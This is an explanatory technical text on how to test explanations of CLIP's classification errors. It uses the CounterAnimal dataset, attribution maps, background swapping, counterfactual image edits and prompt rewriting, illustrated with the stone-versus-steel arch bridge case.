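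Suppose two archives each contain 200 photographs of steel arch bridges, but one also has 300 of stone arch bridges and the other has only 20. In both, CLIP gives the label "steel arch bridge" to 90% of the steel bridges, 40% of the stone ones, and nothing else. In the first archive, 120 of the 300 photographs with this label show stone bridges, so 40% of the labels are wrong. In the second, 8 of the 188 labels are wrong, or about 4%. CLIP's error rate on stone bridges is the same in both archives, but only the first archive's users are likely to notice the errors.

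The error rate also depends on the mix of stone bridges. Suppose that CLIP mislabels 50% of bridges with a single arch and 20% of those with several, and that the confirmation set contains equal numbers of both. The overall error rate is then 35%. In an archive where only one stone bridge in ten has a single arch, the expected rate is 0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 20% = 23%. A tester can adjust only for differences that the labellers recorded, such as the number of arches.

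The user's class list may also differ from ImageNet's, in which case CLIP chooses from different labels. If a museum sorts photographs into ten types of bridge, including "stone arch bridge", the tester has to run the confirmation set again with that list.

A random sample of the user's own photographs avoids most of these problems and gives a rough idea of how common stone arch bridges are in the archive. If the bridges are rare, though, the user still has to collect photographs of them specifically to estimate the error rate on them.

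## Testing the explanation of a confirmed error

A confirmation set can show that CLIP makes an error on real photographs and roughly how often, but not why. Most reports of an error still include an explanation, and anyone who tries to fix the error will act on that explanation. If CLIP mislabels stone bridges because of the words "steel arch bridge", a better class prompt may be enough, but a new prompt may do very little if the cause is something in the photographs.

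The best-studied case of a real error with a doubtful explanation concerns animals in unusual surroundings. CLIP recognises polar bears less often on grass than on snow, and the obvious explanation is that it relies on the snow.

### Animals in common and uncommon surroundings

Wang, Lin and colleagues built a dataset called CounterAnimal to measure how far CLIP relies on backgrounds (*A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, 2024). They searched for ImageNet animal classes on iNaturalist, a website where people share photographs of wild plants and animals, and took the latest 300 to 800 photographs of each class. They removed photographs that showed the wrong species, several kinds of animal, or an animal that was largely hidden or too small. They then gave each remaining photograph one of 14 background labels, such as "snow", "grass" or "tree".

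Wang and colleagues ran a CLIP ViT-B/32 model trained on LAION-400M, with all 1,000 ImageNet class names as possible answers, and kept a class if accuracy differed by more than five percentage points between backgrounds. For each class they kept, they labeled the photographs with the background where CLIP did best as easy and those with the background where it did worst as hard. This left 45 classes, with 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs. For polar bears, accuracy was 97.6% on snow and 70.9% on grass.

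The table shows several models' accuracy, averaged over the classes. For the last column, Wang and colleagues repeated the selection, replacing CLIP with a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet.

| Classifier | Easy group | Hard group | Difference in points | Difference if ResNet-50 selects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (LAION-400M) | 67.1% | 37.0% | 30.2 | 19.7 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (OpenAI) | 69.1% | 45.6% | 23.5 | 19.8 |
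| CLIP ViT-B/16 (OpenAI) | 73.1% | 56.6% | 16.5 | 17.1 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 (OpenAI) | 85.4% | 70.3% | 15.1 | 14.1 |
| ImageNet ResNet-50 | 81.4% | 66.1% | 15.4 | 27.7 |
| ImageNet ViT-B/16 | 85.0% | 75.0% | 10.0 | 18.4 |
| ImageNet ConvNeXt-B | 88.6% | 80.5% | 8.1 | 14.4 |

Choosing the best and worst backgrounds by a CLIP model's accuracy exaggerates the difference between them for that model. Suppose a class has five backgrounds with 150 photographs each, and the true accuracy is 60% on all of them. Chance alone would put the best background about nine points above the worst, which is enough for the class to be included in the dataset. Models that weren't used to choose the backgrounds give a fairer figure. One of these, OpenAI's ViT-B/32, was still 23.5 points less accurate on the hard group than on the easy group, so most of the difference is real. But some classes don't show it. The same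 model recognised hyenas slightly more often in the hard group, on roads, than in the easy group, on grass.

The selection also affects which kind of classifier looks better. Wang and colleagues conclude that ImageNet classifiers rely less than CLIP on the backgrounds in CounterAnimal. But when the selection was based on ResNet-50, the ImageNet ViT-B/16 lost slightly more accuracy than OpenAI's CLIP model of the same size. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that each kind of training data contains its own misleading backgrounds. That may be right, but the same reversal would occur if the two kinds of model tended to misclassify different photographs for any reason.

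#### What else differs between the groups

The errors are real, but the backgrounds may not be the cause. On the dataset's project page, *Do CLIPs Always Generalize Better than ImageNet Models?*, Wang and colleagues write that the drop in accuracy quantifies how much models rely on backgrounds. But the two groups of photographs also show different animals and were taken at different times, so these differences could contribute to the drop.

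Arctic foxes are the clearest example of an animal whose appearance varies with the background. Their coat is usually white in winter and brown or grey in summer, so photographs on snow will mostly show white foxes and photographs on grass mostly darker ones. The CLIP model used for the selection recognised 67.5% of the foxes on snow and 26.1% of those on grass. A classifier that ignored the background could produce a similar drop if it associated arctic foxes with white fur, and ImageNet's full name for the class is "arctic fox, white fox". Ptarmigans change colour in the same way, and they are also in the dataset with snow as the easy background and grass as the hard one. Pose can vary with the background too. A flamingo photographed against the sky is probably flying, while one photographed against water is probably standing in it.

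Wang and colleagues offer two arguments for the background explanation. For the first, they counted the backgrounds in the 100 LAION-5B images that best matched each animal's name. The easy background was more common for 36 of the 44 animals, as one would expect if CLIP had learned to associate each animal with that background. But arctic foxes are also more likely to have white coats where there is snow, so the counts fit both explanations.

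The other argument is mathematical. Wang and colleagues analyse a simplified CLIP with linear encoders and two features, one for the object and one for the background. The label y is +1 or −1. The object feature has mean y and variance σ². The background feature has mean μa, where a equals y with probability p during training. If p is close to 1 and μ is at least (σ² + 2)/2, the error rate on images whose background contradicts the label is at least

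1 − Φ(κ), with κ proportional to σ² + 2 − 2μp,

apart from a term that vanishes as the training set grows. Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Under these conditions κ is at most about zero, so the simplified model gets at least half of such images wrong. The theorem shows that training on matched images and captions can produce a classifier that relies on backgrounds. It can't tell us how much of the drop on CounterAnimal has this cause.

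Researchers still use the dataset to test whether classifiers rely on backgrounds. *SwordBench* (2026), for example, trains on the dataset's animals in common surroundings and tests on them in uncommon ones. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) trains classifiers on pairs of similar animals, such as ptarmigans and prairie chickens, with each animal in only one kind of setting, and then tests them with the settings swapped. A classifier that has only seen ptarmigans on snow could fail on ptarmigans in grass because of the birds' brown plumage rather than the grass.

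### Blocking parts of the photograph

Agarwal and colleagues tested the background explanation directly by measuring which parts of each photograph CLIP used for its answer.

1. Group the image patches that have similar embeddings, using k-means clustering. The published examples use seven groups.
2. Block one group by stopping every layer of the image encoder from attending to its patches, so that they can't influence the image embedding.
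3. Record the fall in similarity to the class that CLIP predicted, Δs_k = s − s_k, where s is the original similarity and s_k the similarity with group k blocked.
4. Repeat this for every group and divide each fall by the total, w_k = Δs_k / Σ_j Δs_j. These weights make a map of the regions that mattered.
5. Compare the map with an outline of the foreground from GroundedSAM, a model that finds and outlines objects named in a text. If the map overlaps mostly with the background, count the error as background-driven.
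6. For the remaining errors, ask GPT-4o whether the predicted class and the correct class look alike. If they do, count the error as a confusion between similar classes.

In CounterAnimal, a CLIP ViT-B/16 misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones. Agarwal and colleagues attribute 6.23% of the errors in the easy group and 7.26% of those in the hard group to the background, and 60.4% of the errors overall to confusion between similar classes. These percentages appear to be shares of the errors rather than of the photographs, because 60.4% is larger than either error rate. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that accuracy is a poor measure of reliance on backgrounds.

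Background errors make up nearly the same share of errors in both groups, but the hard group has more errors and therefore more background errors. As a share of all photographs, they rise from 0.321 × 6.23% = 2.0% to 0.466 × 7.26% = 3.4%. This increase accounts for 1.4 of the 14.5 points between the two error rates, or about a tenth, so if the method is right, the background explanation is mostly wrong.

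There is good evidence that the maps find regions that affect the model's predictions. On ImageNet, Agarwal and colleagues replaced the most important pixels with noise, a few at a time, and tracked how fast accuracy fell. The area under the accuracy curve was 0.18 for their maps and 0.25 for the next best method, where a lower number means a faster fall.

#### An error that the map would miss

A region can matter for an answer without being the reason the answer is wrong. In an invented example, CLIP labels a photograph of a polar bear on grass "brown bear", with a similarity of 0.26 to "brown bear" and 0.25 to "polar bear". Blocking the bear lowers the similarity to "brown bear" by 0.10, while blocking the grass lowers it by only 0.01, so the map highlights the bear. GPT-4o replies that the two kinds of bear look alike, and the error is counted as a confusion between similar classes. But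 putting the same bear on snow raises its similarity to "polar bear" to 0.28 and leaves "brown bear" at 0.26. CLIP then labels the bear correctly, which shows that the background decided the answer, although the method attributed the error to the similarity between the classes.

This happens because the method measures what supports the predicted class, while CLIP may misclassify the hard photographs because they lack something that supports the correct one. Blocking parts of a photograph can't show the effect of snow that isn't in it. Confusion between similar classes and reliance on backgrounds can also contribute to the same error, since a background matters most when two animals are hard to tell apart. The estimate of one tenth is therefore probably too low, though nobody knows by how much.

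The later steps also favour the foreground. Agarwal and colleagues prompt GroundedSAM with the class name and "foreground objects", so a distracting bucket next to an animal counts as foreground. In CounterAnimal, the hard background for dung beetles is a person's hand, which GroundedSAM may well outline along with the beetle. On ImageNet, its outlines had an average overlap of 0.93 with existing ones, but Agarwal and colleagues show only examples for CounterAnimal. GPT-4o receives only the two class names, not the photograph, so its answer can't show that the resemblance caused the error. ImageNet contains many related animals, so a wrong answer for an animal will often be a similar animal, whatever caused the error.

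### Removing or replacing the background

A more direct test is to remove the background. Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, used a model that divides an image into separate objects to cut out the animal, then put it on plain grey and enlarged it to fill the picture. If backgrounds caused the whole difference between CounterAnimal's groups, the difference should disappear. For a CLIP ViT-L/14, the difference fell from 15.0 to 8.5 points, so more than half remained. For some other CLIP models, it hardly changed.

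Each image gives several cut-outs, and Rubinstein and colleagues kept the one with the highest probability for the correct class. This could favour pieces of background that happen to score highly for that class. They checked 100 images from Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, and found that the rule had picked something other than the bird in only five. When they chose the cut-out without using the correct label, the difference on CounterAnimal was 8.8 points, almost the same as when they used it. The choice of cut-out is therefore unlikely to explain the result.

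The enlargement is a bigger problem, because it changes both the background and the size of the animal. If animals in the hard group tend to be smaller in the picture, some of the 6.5 points may come from showing them larger. Rubinstein and colleagues also tried AlphaCLIP, a version of CLIP that takes the outline as an extra input and leaves the background in place. With AlphaCLIP, the difference fell only from 17.0 to 15.2 points, but the model still receives the background and may use it.

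Backgrounds can cause errors, however. On Waterbirds, *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that OpenAI's CLIP was right on 88.3% of waterbirds shown on water and 70.1% of those shown on land. Both groups used the same kinds of cut-out birds, so the other explanations for CounterAnimal's drop, such as a summer coat, hardly apply here. The most reasonable reading of CounterAnimal is that backgrounds contribute to the drop but probably don't explain most of it.

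#### Testing backgrounds with edited images

Agarwal and colleagues used COVAR, their benchmark of edited ImageNet photographs, to separate the effect of the background from the effects of size, viewpoint and position. Some results strongly suggest that the background matters. CLIP often answered "locomotive" or "bullet train" for all kinds of objects when there was a railway track in the background. When they shrank an elephant in front of a track, CLIP called it a "freight car". For OpenAI's ViT-B/16, the share of errors attributed to the background rose from 15.6% to 33.9% when the object became smaller, which is one more reason to control for size in CounterAnimal.

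But Emu2, the image-editing model, may change the object even when instructed to leave it alone, and the models that change the viewpoint or extend the scene can introduce faults of their own. The reported drops also come from comparing edited images with original photographs. A fairer comparison would use only edited images, such as zebras that Emu2 placed in a savanna and zebras that it placed in a kitchen.

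For CounterAnimal, a tester could exchange the backgrounds between the two groups. This means cutting out polar bears from both, pasting each onto snow and onto grass taken from other photographs, and keeping the size the same. Suppose that CLIP's accuracy came out like this:

| Source of the bear | Pasted onto snow | Pasted onto grass |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs on snow | 96% | 90% |
| Photographs on grass | 80% | 72% |

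Accuracy falls by 24 points from the top left to the bottom right. Changing only the background lowers it by 6 or 8 points, and changing only the bears lowers it by 16 or 18. On these invented numbers, about 7 of the 24 points come from the background and 17 from the bears. All four groups consist of pasted images, so faults in the pasting are unlikely to affect one group more than the others.

### Editing an image until CLIP changes its answer

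Exchanging backgrounds requires a suspected cause. Without one, a tester can run a search for a change to the image that affects CLIP's answer. Augustin and colleagues did this for the misclassified viaducts with DiG-IN, this time starting from a real photograph instead of a prompt. The search adjusts the generator's inputs to raise the probability of a chosen class while keeping the image as close as possible to the original. The result is called a counterfactual image because it shows what would have had to be different for CLIP to give another answer.

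Edits to the viaduct images suggested that the shape of the arch caused the error. A person looking only at the original mistakes might just as easily have blamed the stone, the river or the width of the bridge. The edits are also stronger evidence than a map of important regions, because changing the image changed CLIP's prediction.

The edit shows that its changes were together enough to change CLIP's answer on that photograph, but not which of them was responsible. A search that reshapes an arch may also smooth the stone, brighten the sky or add a faint pattern that nobody notices. There is also more than one small edit that works. A search with a different starting point or measure of closeness might have altered the railings instead.

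A small shift in similarity may also be enough to change the label. In one of the misclassified viaduct photographs, the similarity for "steel arch bridge" was only 0.015 higher than for "viaduct", so any edit that more than reverses that gap will change the label, even if it has nothing to do with the original error. Testers should therefore record how much each edit changes the difference between the two similarities, as well as whether the label changes.

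To test the arch explanation, a tester could make three edits to each of twenty bridges:

- Change the shape of the arch and keep the stone.
- Change the stone to steel and keep the shape.
- Change something irrelevant, such as the sky, by about as much.

The explanation is supported if changing the shape consistently moves the similarities towards "viaduct" and no other edit does. The irrelevant edit shows how much editing alone can change the similarities. People should check every edited image without knowing CLIP's answer and discard any in which more has changed than intended.

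The explanation should also predict errors on unedited photographs. If the shape of the arch causes the mistake, stone bridges with that shape should have a higher error rate than other stone bridges of similar width in similar settings. The labellers can record the shape when they label a new confirmation set. A difference in error rate would show that the cause matters in ordinary photographs. The edits help rule out the possibility that the errors come from some other property that tends to accompany the shape.

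### Rewriting the class prompt

Testing whether the prompt causes an error takes less work than testing whether something in the image does. The tester rewrites a class prompt and runs CLIP again on the same photographs. The labels and the model's weights also stay the same, so any change in the predictions must come from the new wording.

Wang and colleagues' results include such a test, although they didn't intend it as one. They first used the single prompt "A photo of …" and later replaced it with the average of OpenAI's 80 prompts. For the CLIP model used to select the photographs, accuracy rose from 37.0% to 43.2% in the hard group and barely changed in the easy group. The difference between the groups shrank from 30.2 to 23.5 percentage points, although the backgrounds hadn't changed.

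They conclude that their selection had "mainly overfit the adopted prompt" and not the particular model. Overfitting to the prompt is only part of the explanation, because the difference also shrank by 3.4 to 5.5 points for three other ViT-B/32 models not used in the selection. Better prompts seem to help somewhat on these photographs in general. Most of the difference remains unexplained, however, and for OpenAI's ViT-B/16 better prompts reduced it by only half a point.

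If rewriting a prompt corrects the error, the old wording contributed to it. The image may have contributed too, because every similarity depends on both the image and the text. For example, snow in the background might raise the image's similarity to "ice bear", ImageNet's first name for the class, more than its similarity to "a large white bear", in which case both the wording and the background matter. A rewrite that doesn't correct the error shows even less about the cause, because the new prompt may have the same fault as the old one.

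#### A test for the bridges

For the stone bridges, the tester could change "steel arch bridge" to "a bridge with an arch made of steel" and leave the other 999 prompts unchanged. CLIP embeds each prompt separately, so the other similarities stay the same. Any label that changes must therefore change to or from the rewritten class.

A useful new prompt lowers the error rate on stone bridges and keeps the accuracy on real steel arch bridges. A prompt in a language that CLIP handles poorly would probably stop it from mislabelling stone bridges, but only because the prompt would no longer match any bridge well. It is best to write several versions in advance and report them all, since the best of thirty will look good partly by luck.

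Because the tester runs both prompts on the same photographs, they can count individual changes. Suppose CLIP mislabels 36 of 90 stone bridges, and the new prompt corrects 20 of these but causes 4 new errors. If the wording had no consistent effect, corrections and new errors would be equally likely, and a split at least as uneven as 20 to 4 would occur only about 0.15% of the time. The error rate falls from 40% to 22%, which suggests that the old name was a large part of the problem but not all of it.

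#### Which errors depend on the wording

Rewriting the prompts probably helps more with some kinds of error than with others. Dreyer and colleagues found that richer prompts made CLIP more robust, particularly when an image contained misleading writing, but that the gains varied between kinds of failure. *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names* changed both the images and the text in a test on fruit. Recolouring the fruit lowered CLIP's accuracy by almost 30 points, which shows that colour matters. Adding attribute words to the prompts recovered less than four of those points, so the short class names were probably not the main obstacle, although other wordings might do better.

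Changing both the image and the class names can also show whether a visual cue causes an error by matching a word in one of the names. "Steel arch bridge" contains the word "arch" and "viaduct" doesn't, so CLIP may be matching the arch in the photograph to that word. A tester could classify the images with reshaped arches under several pairs of names, including "steel bridge" in place of "steel arch bridge" and "stone arch viaduct" in place of "viaduct". If reshaping the arch affects the predictions only when one name mentions an arch and the other doesn't, the error comes from the match between the shape and the word. If the effect is the same under every pair of names, CLIP probably associates the shape itself with steel bridges, and changing the names is unlikely to be enough to fix the error.
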